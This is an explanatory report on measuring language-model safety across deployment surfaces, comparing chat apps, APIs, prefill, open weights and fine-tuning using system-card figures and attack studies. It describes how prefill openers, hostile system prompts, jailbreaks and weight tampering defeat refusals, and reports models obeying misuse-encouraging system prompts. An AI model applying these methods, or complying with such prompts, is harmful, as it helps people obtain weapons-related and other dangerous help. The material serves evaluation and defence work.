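# Reporting AI Model Safety by Deployment Surface and Access Level

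## What a deployment surface is and what each one lets a caller change

A deployment surface is a route through which people can use a large language model, a program that continues text. A caller's access level is what they may see or change on a given surface. A company that has trained a model usually offers it to the public through several surfaces at once. People type questions into a chat app, and software firms send requests to a developer API, an interface through which one program calls another. Some customers pay to train a private copy on their own data, and some developers publish the model's weights (its learned parameters) for anyone to download.

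Access levels matter for safety because whether a model produces harmful output depends partly on what the caller can change. A model may refuse to help with a weapon in the app but comply after a caller has fine-tuned it on a hundred examples. A developer who tests only the app won't learn how the model behaves for callers with more access.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts outside evaluators' access into black-box, grey-box and white-box levels, which run roughly from sending inputs and reading outputs to working on the model's internals. It ties each level to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. These levels describe the access a developer grants to an evaluator, and they are too broad for comparing the routes the public uses. A chat app and a developer API are both black-box, but an attacker can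 do quite different things with them.

### How a chat model produces an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next in a text. The serving software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text, until the model produces a marker that ends the answer. The choice of token is usually partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. The model can therefore refuse a request on one try and comply when the same request is repeated.

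The model receives a whole conversation as one long text. The text starts with the system prompt, which contains instructions from the developer, a customer or the user, depending on the surface. The earlier turns follow, then the newest message, then a marker that opens the assistant's turn, where the model begins writing. The special markers that separate these parts make up the chat template. They are the only part of the text that distinguishes the developer's words from a stranger's, and the model treats the two differently only because its training rewarded doing so.

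Whoever assembles the text has a good deal of power. In an app, the developer's software assembles it and the user supplies only the user's turns. With an API, the customer does much of this work. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), an engineering study in which two language models designed a steering program for a tractor, documents how two current APIs divide the work. Its researchers sent no system prompt, which an app user cannot arrange. With Claude Fable 5.1, they re-sent the full conversation at every turn. With GPT-6 Astra, as they set it up, OpenAI's server kept the conversation and chained each new message to it. Unless the provider checks, a caller who re-sends the conversation can alter what the assistant supposedly said earlier, which is not possible for a caller who relies on the server's copy.

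Some providers also allow prefill, where the caller writes the start of the model's answer and the model continues it. A raw completion endpoint drops the chat template, so the model continues plain text. Such endpoints are still in use. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), for example, used a text-completion endpoint for a base model (one without the later training that makes a chat assistant) and a chat endpoint for chat models, both through OpenRouter, a third-party gateway.

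### Protections inside and outside the weights

Some protection is trained into the model's weights. After a model has learned from a large body of text, the developer trains it further to decline certain requests and sometimes to lose certain knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. This protection is present on every surface, but anyone who can retrain the weights can remove it. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against retraining and related attacks. Every model, including those with defences against such attacks, could be made to produce harmful answers while staying useful for ordinary work.

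External safeguards are separate from the model's weights and include request filters, classifiers that check answers, and monitoring for abusive accounts. Two products with identical weights can have different safeguards, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows. Fable 5 is for general use and has classifiers for cybersecurity and biology, among other topics. When the cybersecurity classifiers are triggered, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over. Mythos 5 is available to vetted partners with the relevant classifiers removed. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

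A developer's own system prompt is hard to classify because it lies outside the weights but works only as far as the model follows it. It also covers only the surface where the developer writes it. Anthropic found in testing that the model behind Fable 5 had become worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and it largely dealt with the problem by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat app. That update does not apply when a company calls the same model through the API with its own system prompt.

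### From model cards to system cards

Developers report all this in model cards, which began as much shorter documents. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone releasing a trained model attach a record of one to two pages. They presented it at a conference in January 2019, after researchers had shown that commercial face-analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women, which nobody had discovered until the systems were in use. The proposed card has nine sections, running from the model's version and intended uses through its metrics and data to ethical considerations and caveats. None of them is about people deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. The paper puts most emphasis on breaking results down by characteristics such as age and sex, by combinations of those characteristics, and by the instruments and environments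 in which the model would work. Its two worked examples are a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments.

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, defines system cards as technical reports on how AI systems "are developed, evaluated and deployed". The card it analyses runs past 300 pages, with chapters on catastrophic risk, cyber capability, harmful requests, attacks on agents, and the model's alignment, possible welfare and general capabilities. Anthropic states that, unless a passage specifies otherwise, the results come from the final fixed version of the model, not from earlier versions saved during training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a web document with a dated change log, and OpenAI revised its alignment section six days after publication. In a shorter overview, OpenAI highlights results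 on harmful requests to agents, difficult requests taken from real use, and age limits for users under 18.

These documents still break results down, but they don't consistently do so by surface. Anthropic ran 300 harmful prompts to test election-related misuse and reports results separately for the API without a system prompt and for the chat app. Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 99.33% of them on the API, which works out to two failures, and to all of them in the app. For the alignment chapter, however, Anthropic mostly tested the Mythos 5 model itself under various system prompts rather than products such as the app. Someone who wants to know how the app behaves can use the election figures directly but has to infer its behavior from the alignment figures.

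### Attack success rate

Adversarial testing usually measures the attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers usually use this term to mean the share of attack goals achieved, although the name suggests the share of attacks that worked. A goal is one harmful request from a test set, and the paper notes that researchers differ in how many tries they allow per goal.

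Take *n* test cases and *K* attempts at each. The attempt-level rate is the number of successful attempts divided by *nK*. The case-level rate is the number of cases with at least one success, divided by *n*. If each attempt at a case succeeds independently with probability *p*, then the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. The chance rises only because the attacker tries more times, using the same attack on the same model.

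Repeated attempts can greatly increase an attack's chance of success. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model, 50 times each at a high temperature, and at least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 31% with a single try, and 88% for the best of 17 purpose-built attack methods, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges. Current models give way far less often, but their measured success rates still depend on the number of attempts. In a test of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, the security firm Gray Swan found a single-attempt success rate of 0.1% for each of Claude Mythos 5, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8. After 100 attempts the rates were 4.8%, 6.1% and 9.6% respectively, differences that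 a model card with only the single-attempt rate would not have shown.

The share of attempts that succeed and the number of scenarios with at least one success can move in opposite directions. Anthropic reports a test of Mythos 5 as a coding agent in which an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Without extra safeguards, 0.45% of attempts succeeded (about 36 of 8,000), across 8 scenarios. With the safeguards on, 0.41% succeeded (about 33), across 11 scenarios. Anthropic attributes the rise in scenarios to some that went from no successes in 200 attempts to one, and finds no statistically meaningful difference. That explanation is convincing, but a reader could not have reached it from the scenario counts alone.

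A person or program also has to decide which answers count as successes. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, using 50 requests and the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B. A judge that only checked whether refusal phrases were absent marked 48 of the 50 as successes. A language model that graded how specific and convincing the answers were marked none. Many of the supposed successes were probably not answers. On another model in the same study, 31 of 50 selected responses just translated the request back into English.

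Judge error is a particular problem when comparing surfaces. If a judge recognises a fraction *t* of harmful answers and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of harmless ones, a true rate *a* will be measured on average as *ta* + *f*(1 − *a*). Chouldechova and colleagues construct two systems with the same true rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge's errors are mostly false flags on the first system and mostly misses on the second. Text from a raw completion endpoint looks unlike a chat answer, so a judge built for chat answers may make different errors on it, and a tester should check for this before attributing a difference in measured rates to the endpoint.

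For these reasons, *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, records each attack result with its target model, judge, access assumptions and attempt budget. Where a study left those out, the survey makes a narrower qualitative claim.

### Surfaces and controls

The table shows what a caller can typically change on each surface. Providers vary, so a tester should check each entry for the particular service. "Filters" covers all external safeguards, and the last column is about the developer that trained the model.

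| Surface | System prompt | Earlier assistant turns | First words of the answer | Tools | Training data | Weights | Removal of filters | Can the developer watch and revoke? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | Preferences only | No | No | From a fixed menu | No | No | No | Yes |
| Developer API | Yes | Often | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| API with prefill | Yes | Often | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
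| Raw completion endpoint | Yes, as plain text | Yes, as plain text | Yes | Only through the caller's own software | No | No | Rarely | Yes, if the developer runs it |
| Fine-tuning API | Yes | Often | Varies | Yes | Yes | Indirectly, through training | No | Yes |
| Third-party host | Usually | Usually | Varies | Varies | Varies | Rarely | The host decides | Only through the host, if at all |
| Vetted access | Yes | Often | Varies | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | Some, by agreement | Yes |
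| Open weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The last column matters as much as the others because it covers what happens after an attack works. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a developer that hosts its own model can do: monitor use, limit its rate, cut off an account, update the safeguards, or withdraw the model. None of these is possible for a downloaded copy. The paper makes the same contrast for fine-tuning. A provider can detect and stop a customer who removes the safety training through its API, but not someone who does so with downloaded weights. Two surfaces with the same attack success rate may therefore carry quite different risks, since a successful method may soon stop working on the one the developer hosts.

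Third-party hosts, which range from large cloud services such as AWS Bedrock to specialists such as Together AI and Groq, are the hardest row to fill in. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, scored seven third-party hosts on transparency and found the main gaps in their disclosure of changes from upstream and of quantization, which means storing the weights at lower precision to save money. A quantized copy is not quite the model that the developer tested. Outsiders also often cannot match the version in a developer's own app to a version on its API.

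### The ordering rule

Some surfaces in the table offer everything another surface does and more, as an API with prefill does compared with the same API without it. This relation alone is enough to work out which test results carry over.

Let surface B give the caller every control that surface A gives, plus at least one other. Let both serve the same snapshot behind the same external safeguards, and fix the test cases, the judge and the number of attempts. Now take the best possible attack on A. An attacker on B can run it unchanged and leave the additional controls alone. The model then receives the same text, the same filters inspect it, and the attack succeeds as often as it did on A. The best attack on B is either this one or a better one. Hence

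best rate on B ≥ best rate on A.

If the best attack on the API with prefill succeeds in 5% of cases, then no attack on the plain API succeeds more often than that. An attack that works on the plain API will also work with prefill, so a bad result on the plain API is bad news for both. But a good result on the plain API puts no upper limit on the success rate with prefill. Most published safety results are good results from surfaces that give callers few controls, so they put no upper limit on how often attacks succeed on surfaces with more controls.

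Computer security researchers have relied on this reasoning for years. In work on image classifiers, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) treats black-box access as a strict subset of white-box access, so an attacker who sees the model's internals should do at least as well as one who does not. When black-box attacks did better in experiments, the paper took this as a sign that the defence had interfered with the white-box attack without making the model safer.

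Attacks that alter a model can recover far more supposedly removed knowledge than attacks through the prompt. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods, meant to remove hazardous biology knowledge, on Llama 3 8B Instruct, a 2024 model. The method with the best overall score cut accuracy on a multiple-choice biology test from 70% to 26%, about chance. The best of five prompt-based attacks raised accuracy only to 28%, while the best attack that altered the model itself raised it to 66%. Someone testing this model through a chat window would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The 2026 *TamperBench* results give no reason to think that newer open-weight models avoid this problem.

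Applying the rule takes care because surfaces that look nested may not be. A developer API lets the caller write any system prompt, but the caller may not know the chat app's exact prompt, tools and settings, and so cannot reproduce them. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher on APIs than in the corresponding chatbots. Varying the system prompts, sampling parameters and reasoning settings on the API did not reliably close the gap. The tests measured accuracy and consistency, not resistance to attack, but if an API cannot reproduce the app's ordinary answers, attacks on the API are doubtful evidence of how the app would respond to them.

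Protective behaviour also differs between surfaces, and the direction of the difference depends on the model. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) compares how four models respond when a user may need protecting. Claude recommended separation in 22 of 30 responses over the API but in only 3 through the text interface. Gemini and GPT never recommended it over the API, but they and the fourth model each did so 21 to 26 times through the text interface. The researchers collected GPT's interface responses through a task-oriented version of ChatGPT, which makes its two sets of results harder to compare. Claude and Gemini still moved in opposite directions, so no single correction factor could convert API results into text-interface results for all four models.

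Even where the controls are nested, the rule fails if the external safeguards differ. Anthropic tested prompt injection against models browsing the web, with ten attempts in each of 129 environments. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts on Mythos 5 and 31.5% on Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning off. With the safeguards then in use, the rates fell to 6.5% and 0.5%, and an updated set reduced the Mythos 5 rate to zero. The safeguards affected the results far more than the choice between these two models did. Similarly, a fine-tuning service with strict filters could be safer than a plain API with weak ones, even though its customers control more. To use the ordering rule, a tester therefore has to compare surfaces with the same filters, or with none.

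The other failure occurs because the rule concerns the best possible attack on B, but testers run only the attacks they have. Che and colleagues compared prompt attacks with two kinds of fine-tuning on 65 versions of their unlearned model. By the rule, an attacker with the weights should never do worse than one with only prompts. The better of the two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 versions, but matched or beat a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute on only 60. In the other five cases, a ceiling estimated from fine-tuning would have been too low, and someone relying on it would have judged the chat surface safer than it was.

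Fine-tuning is still the better basis for a cautious estimate, since it missed only a handful of times and prompt attacks alone would have missed far more. But the rate measured on B is only a lower bound on B's worst case, and it is an upper bound for A only to the extent that the testers tried hard. If a surface with more caller controls appears safer in a report than one with fewer, behind the same filters, the most likely explanation is a weak attack on the first surface. The remedy is to test that surface again with the attack that worked on the second.

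## Testing with system prompts written by the developer, the customer or an attacker

A developer API lets callers write the system prompt, while a chat app normally doesn't. Developers put safety instructions in the system prompt because rewriting a page of text is much quicker than retraining a model. API customers usually use it to describe the assistant's job, such as answering questions about a bank's accounts, but an attacker with an API account can use it to tell the model to help with crimes.

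Developers train chat models to follow the system prompt closely, so safety instructions in it work well, but hostile instructions may work well too.

An API provider may send the model the customer's system prompt alone or put its own text in front of it. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company inserts a safety prompt before every conversation and appends the customer's system message to it. Customers can't delete the safety instructions, though they may be able to persuade the model not to follow them. A tester who leaves the system prompt empty on such an API is still testing the model with the provider's text in place.

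### Running the same requests under four prompts

The basic test runs one set of harmful requests four times, changing only the system prompt. The model snapshot, external filters, sampling settings, judge and number of attempts stay fixed, because a change in any of them could be mistaken for an effect of the system prompt.

1. With no system prompt, the result depends on the model's training, plus any filters and any text the provider adds out of sight.
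2. With the shipped prompt, the tester uses the exact text from the developer's own product and records its date. xAI publishes the prompts of its consumer products. If a developer doesn't, the tester has to use the product itself, which brings in the app's tools and filters as well.
3. With an ordinary customer's prompt, the model is, say, a shop assistant or a homework tutor, and the text doesn't mention safety. Several such prompts are better than one. This is the situation of anyone who uses a chatbot that another company has built on the API.
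4. With an adversarial prompt, the customer is the attacker. The tester should try jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get around a model's refusals, and also plain instructions to assist with something harmful. A model can resist one and obey the other.

Each run also needs harmless requests on similar subjects, because a system prompt that made the model refuse everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Testers should repeat the runs with the shipped and ordinary prompts with jailbreaks added to the user's message, since users of an honest company's chatbot can attack it too.

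Using the same requests in every run lets the tester compare them one by one. Suppose that, out of *n* requests, the model answers *b* only when the shipped prompt is absent and *c* only when it is present. The prompt has lowered the failure rate by (*b* − *c*)/*n*, with a standard error of about

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

With 1,000 requests, *b* = 12 and *c* = 2, the reduction is 1.0 percentage point and the standard error is about 0.4 points.

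A model might answer 1% of harmful requests with the developer's system prompt, 15% with no system prompt and 14% with a shop assistant's prompt. The developer's prompt would then be preventing most of the harmful answers, and the shop would lose that protection by using its own prompt. If all three rates were 1%, the protection would have to come from training or filters, and the shop would have it too.

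### Grok 4 on the API and on the web

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), last updated in August of that year, has separate columns for the API and for "Web", which covers the consumer apps. xAI wrote a set of requests with clear criminal intent and had another model judge whether Grok 4 answered them. It then repeated the requests with jailbreaks, placed either in the user's message or in the system message. Grok 4 answered a share of 0.00 of the direct requests on both surfaces. With jailbreaks in the user's message the shares were 0.00 on the API and 0.01 on Web. With jailbreaks in the system message the API figure was 0.01, and the Web column has a dash.

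xAI explains the dash: Web doesn't accept custom system prompts from users. The reader learns that no result is missing, because app users can't attempt this attack. A 0.00 would have meant something weaker, namely that xAI tried the attack and it failed, and a better attack might not fail. The dash will remain correct for as long as xAI keeps that control away from app users.

The other dashes in the Web column are unexplained. They cover AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out malicious tasks with tools (0.14 on the API), and AgentDojo, which tests prompt injection (0.02). They also cover a persuasion game, a set of hacking challenges and a multiple-choice quiz on cybersecurity. Another table, on dishonesty, political bias and sycophancy, has no Web column. The tests with tools may be impractical in an app, which would justify leaving them blank. But that can't explain the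 missing result for the cybersecurity quiz, because xAI ran the biology and chemistry parts of the same benchmark on Web.

A reader can't assume that the API figures fill these gaps, because the same model can score differently on the two surfaces. On a dangerous-capability test of troubleshooting virology experiments, run with safeguards removed, Grok 4 scored 0.60 on the API and 0.71 on Web. xAI doesn't explain the difference, though the app's tools might be responsible.

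The zeros are also imprecise, because xAI rounded to two decimal places and the test set had thousands of requests. If there were 3,000, a score of 0.00 could mean up to 14 harmful answers, and 0.01 could mean 15 to 44. The gap between the API and Web under user jailbreaks could then be anywhere from 1 to 44 harmful answers.

xAI had described the requests in its earlier tests as covering six languages, but xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) disclosed in November that a settings error had limited those tests to English. On the full multilingual set, with xAI's production system prompt, Grok 4.1 answered 0.07 of direct requests when it reasoned first and 0.05 when it didn't. xAI warns against comparing these figures with the old ones, and they don't prove that Grok 4 was equally weak. But Grok 4's score of 0.00 came from the English-only tests, so it isn't evidence about requests in Arabic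 or Russian.

The main problem for API customers is that xAI put Grok 4's refusal policy in the system prompt. xAI reports that the model refuses "far more harmful requests" with the policy there, and that jailbreaks succeed far less often when the prompt also warns about them. xAI doesn't report how many fewer harmful requests Grok 4 refuses without this text, and it gives no figure for the model under an ordinary customer's prompt.

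xAI also does not explain what happens to the policy when a Grok 4 customer writes a system prompt. If xAI always adds the policy, the API's 0.00 is relevant to every caller, but if the customer's text replaces it, the 0.00 applies to hardly any of the products that companies build on the API. The 0.01 for system-message jailbreaks is unclear in the same way, because the attack may have appeared alongside the policy or replaced it.

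Without the refusal policy, xAI's input filters would still cover biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material on both surfaces. But xAI judged the policy sufficient on its own for cyberattacks, so a caller who escaped it would face only whatever refusals the model had learned in training.

### What happened to the split in later cards

xAI's later cards dropped the API and Web columns. The Grok 4 Fast card, published a month after the Grok 4 update, split the results by whether the model reasons before answering, as did the Grok 4.1 card. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) instead compares a single agent with several agents working together. The company then began to trade as SpaceXAI, and its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) give one safety result per test for each model.

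The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered. The figures for the first four models are rounded to whole percentages.

| Model | How the card splits results | Direct requests | Attack in user message | Attack in system message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | API / Web | 0% / 0% | 0% / 1% | 1% / not possible |
| Grok 4 Fast | Reasoning / none | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 1% |
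| Grok 4.1 | Reasoning / none | 7% / 5% | 2% / 0% | 2% / 0% |
| Grok 4.20 | One agent / several | 0% / 0% | 1% / 2% | 0% / 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | No split | 1.1% | 0.73%, both combined | 0.73%, both combined |
| Grok 4.6 | No split | 0.93% | 0.04%, position not given | 0.04%, position not given |

xAI counted a jailbreak of Grok 4.1 as successful only if the model answered a request it would otherwise have refused. The 2% success rate under attack therefore adds to the 7% of requests the model answered when asked directly, and doesn't show that the model refuses better under attack. If both tests used the same requests, someone who tried each request directly and then with the jailbreak would get answers to about 9% of them (0.07 + 0.93 × 0.02).

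Without the old columns, readers also have to guess which users the system-message results for Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 apply to. Both cards list the consumer apps as the place where the model was available, but according to the Grok 4 card, those apps don't let users write a system prompt. The results may be meant for API customers, whom xAI mentions in its usage rules for Grok 4.20.

For Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI merged the two kinds of attack into a single success rate of 0.73%. It doesn't publish the share *s* of attacks that were in the system message, so the success rate of those attacks could be as high as 0.73%/*s*, which is about 1.5% if *s* is a half and 7.3% if it is a tenth. This omission matters more for Grok 4.5 than for earlier models because Grok 4.5 launched on the API, in coding tools and through outside gateways, with the consumer apps to follow. The rate also describes a fixed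 collection of attacks, not what a determined attacker could develop. FAR.AI, a research organisation, calculated in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested.

With Grok 4.6, the rate on standard jailbreaks fell to 0.04%. On StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, it rose from 1.5% for Grok 4.5 to 3.9%. SpaceXAI no longer mentions attacks in the system message. It says extra filters, including those for self-harm and for biological and chemical weapons, run "on some deployment surfaces", but doesn't name the surfaces. A company that uses Grok 4.6 through a gateway such as OpenRouter can't tell from this whether its users have those filters.

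The newest release is Grok 4.7, from September 2026. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) announces an "entirely new safeguard stack" and the company's best results yet on refusals and jailbreaks. It gives no figures by deployment surface and none for hostile system prompts. Since the safeguards are new, readers can't use the Grok 4.6 results in place of the missing figures.

### Models that obey a hostile system prompt

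Jailbreak templates are only one way to misuse a system prompt, and testing other ways may reveal more. In the refusal test reported in the Grok 4.20 card, jailbreaks in the system message succeeded at a rate of 0.00. xAI also ran an automated audit in which another program built detailed scenarios and pressed the model to cooperate with misuse. In the scenarios with tools, Grok 4.20 cooperated at a rate of 0.18, which rose to 0.32 when the system prompt was overridden with one encouraging misuse.

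xAI attributes this to an improvement: Grok 4.20 follows system prompts better than its predecessors did, including bad ones. The older models fit that account. The override left Grok 4's rate unchanged at 0.16 and took Grok 4.1's from 0.24 to 0.20. By the ordering rule, a real fall is impossible for the best attack. Grok 4.1's lower figure must reflect chance or a poor override, and xAI doesn't report how many scenarios it ran. The rise for Grok 4.20 is much larger, and there is a plausible mechanism behind it, so it deserves more weight.

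A tester who had used only the jailbreak templates would have concluded that hostile system prompts were no threat to Grok 4.20. The templates add an attack to a single harmful request, whereas the audit places the model in a longer scenario with an operator who wants harm done. The tests also use different judges, so the difference between their rates is meaningless. But an API customer can use either approach, so a report on the API should include both tests.

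Anthropic had reported similar behaviour a year earlier, in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. It found that versions of the model saved during training were too ready to obey system prompts that asked for harmful behaviour, including help planning terrorist attacks. Further training largely corrected this before release. Claude Opus 4 is now several generations old, but the Grok 4.20 audit shows the problem can return as models get better at following instructions.

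The system prompt may also affect comparisons between models even without an attacker. The rate of harmful compliance on AgentHarm rose from 0.14 for Grok 4 on the API to 0.30 for Grok 4.20, and the attack success rate on AgentDojo rose from 0.02 to 0.33. xAI tested Grok 4 with its protective system prompt but doesn't specify which prompt it used for Grok 4.20. The newer model may be much easier to misuse, or part of the increase may come from testing it without the protective prompt.

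### When the repair is in the app's own prompt

Anthropic fixed Claude Fable 5's regression on suicide and self-harm largely through the claude.ai system prompt. That was sensible for the app, but the fix doesn't extend to the companionship or tutoring products that other companies build on the API.

Users of such a product are protected by the model's training, where the regression occurred, and by whatever the company thinks to put in its own prompt. External filters could catch some conversations, but blocking an answer is a poor remedy here. In its test of self-harm conversations, SpaceXAI counts a refusal as a failure if the model doesn't also direct the person to help, so a filter that ended the conversation with an error message would always fail. Grok 4.6 failed in 0.84% of cases on this test.

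To find out how exposed API users are, a tester would run the same conversations with the old claude.ai prompt, the new one, an ordinary customer's prompt and no prompt. Comparing the results for the old and new claude.ai prompts shows how much the new prompt fixed. Comparing the results for the new claude.ai prompt and the customer's prompt shows how much protection the customer's users lack.

xAI's work on honesty in Grok 4 Fast is a useful precedent. xAI used MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when someone pressures it to lie. With the deployed prompt, Grok 4 Fast was dishonest in 47% of cases with reasoning and 63% without. When xAI added a short instruction to be truthful, the rates fell to 21% and 54%. It printed the instruction and advised developers who care about truthfulness to include it and to keep reasoning on. The advice about reasoning matters, because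 the instruction alone helped much less without it.

The card is an imperfect example. In one passage xAI says it has added an honesty instruction to Grok 4 Fast's system prompt, but a few paragraphs later it says the deployed prompt contains no such instruction. The second statement fits the figures, because adding the instruction in testing would have made little difference if the prompt already had it. Grok 4's dishonesty rate of 43% was measured with an honesty instruction, so it can't be compared directly with Grok 4 Fast's 47%, which was measured without one. With the instruction, Grok 4 Fast does far better than Grok 4. Still, an API customer can add the printed instruction to a product and know roughly what to expect. A developer that fixes a self-harm problem in its app's prompt can likewise give its API customers the wording, the failure rates before and after, and a warning that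 their own products don't have the fix yet.

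## Testing when the caller writes the start of the answer or skips the chat format

Prefill lets the caller write the start of the model's answer, where a well-trained model could otherwise refuse. A customer who only writes a hostile system prompt still leaves the start of the answer to the model.

The feature has ordinary uses. A program that needs JSON, a structured data format, can start the answer with an opening brace, and the model will usually continue in JSON. A translation service can prefill the line that introduces the translation so the model doesn't add a preamble. In *Prefill-Based Jailbreak*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain that a prefilled opening can hold a model to a format more consistently than instructions alone. An attacker uses the same control to start the answer with a few words of agreement.

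### Why a few words can undo a refusal

Let *x* be everything the model receives before its answer, and let *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on be the tokens of the answer. Normally the model samples its first token from P(*y*₁ | *x*) and each later token given *x* and the tokens so far. With prefill, the caller fixes the first *k* tokens as *ŷ*₁, …, *ŷ*ₖ, and sampling begins one token later:

*y*ₖ₊₁ ~ P( · | *x*, *ŷ*₁, …, *ŷ*ₖ).

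The weights are the same as before. But the model is now continuing a text that it might never have written.

To see why that matters, let *a* be an agreeing opening and *h* a harmful continuation. The chance that the model produces both without help is

P(*a*, *h* | *x*) = P(*a* | *x*) × P(*h* | *x*, *a*).

Suppose safety training has cut the chance that a model opens its answer by agreeing to a harmful request to one in a million, but the chance of a harmful continuation after such an opening is still 90%. The model looks extremely safe in a chat window. A caller with prefill can write the agreeing opening themselves, and the attack then succeeds 90% of the time. Training on ordinary answers does little to reduce that 90%, because the model almost never starts by agreeing. Kien Do (2026), a developer at the security vendor Trend Micro, cites earlier work by Qi and colleagues, which found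 that chat models' safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens.

Training for deeper refusal is also meant to reduce the second factor. The developer starts some training answers with agreement and rewards the model for refusing anyway. *INSEP* (2026), a defence designed mainly against people who edit refusals out of a model's weights, trains with 86 agreeing openers in various styles. Each harmful request gets a randomly drawn opener at every training step, so that the model can't just learn to refuse after one particular phrase. The evaluation uses different openers from the training. Anyone testing such a defence should do the same, because otherwise a good score might only mean that the model has memorised the list.

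*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested a training method, aimed mainly at jailbreaks in the prompt, against prefills of 5 to 25 tokens. Across five models, the average attack success rate fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. Three of the models stayed at or below 5.5%, which means the other two still averaged at least 46%. The paper concludes that some models may need training on prefills specifically.

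### FAR.AI's test of 50 open-weight models

Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can prefill its answers. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, FAR.AI, February 2026) is the largest study on the subject, with tests of 50 models from six providers.

The researchers used 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They prepared 115 prefills for each request, using five variants of each of 23 strategies. An openly available model with its refusals removed wrote most of the prefills, so an attacker wouldn't need much skill to do the same. None of the strategies relied on behavior specific to one target model.

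Two other models graded the answers. One rated how much an answer would help someone do harm on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.8 or above counting as a success. The other labelled each answer harmful or not. The main results count an attack as successful only if the answer met the 0.8 threshold and was also labelled harmful. Neither grader saw the prefill, which might have made an answer look more harmful than it was.

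The study reports two rates for each model. The best-strategy rate uses only the strategy that did best on that model, and is the share of requests for which at least one of that strategy's five variants worked. The any-strategy rate is the share of requests for which at least one of the 115 prefills worked.

The researchers also sent each request 115 times without prefill. This matched baseline is the most valuable part of the design. A model that answers a harmful request 2% of the time has about a 90% chance of answering it at least once in 115 independent tries. Comparing 115 prefilled tries with only one plain try would make nearly all of that 90% look like an effect of prefill.

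The mistake would have been large for DeepSeek-R1. The May 2025 version gave harmful answers to 83% of the requests in the baseline, so prefill can have added at most 17 percentage points to its any-strategy rate. Kimi K2 Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models refused most reliably without prefill, so the attack accounts for more of their any-strategy rates.

The baseline also allows for luck in picking the best strategy. Even if all 23 strategies are equally good, the highest result will be slightly inflated by chance, so the researchers sorted the 115 plain answers into 23 groups of five and took the best group. But the plain tries repeated one wording, so they couldn't match the variety of the prefills, which were all meant to differ. A patient attacker without prefill would surely rephrase the request, so the baseline probably underestimates that attacker.

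Even so, prefill has a very large effect. Among the recent large models the study features, the best single strategy succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on over 90% for Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Next Instruct and GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. The any-strategy rate was close to 100% for nearly all of them. Qwen3-Next Thinking had the lowest rate, 75%, which is still high for requests about weapons.

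Success depended heavily on the choice of prefill. Across six models, a generic phrase of agreement worked on an average of 19.6% of requests, a version that named the subject of the request worked on 47.1%, and the best strategy worked on 73.7%. A tester who tries only the familiar generic phrase will therefore badly underestimate the problem. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026), in *Sockpuppetting*, found a similar effect on smaller models, where trying three simple prefills instead of one raised success by up to 38 points, to 90% on Llama-3.1-8B and 99% on Qwen3-8B.

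Larger models were not clearly more resistant to prefill attacks. Within most model families, large and small versions had similar any-strategy rates, and in one Qwen3 family the larger models did worse. But most models score close to 100% on this measure, so it can't show much about the effect of size. Larger models might resist more of the individual strategies and still comply with one of the 115 prefills.

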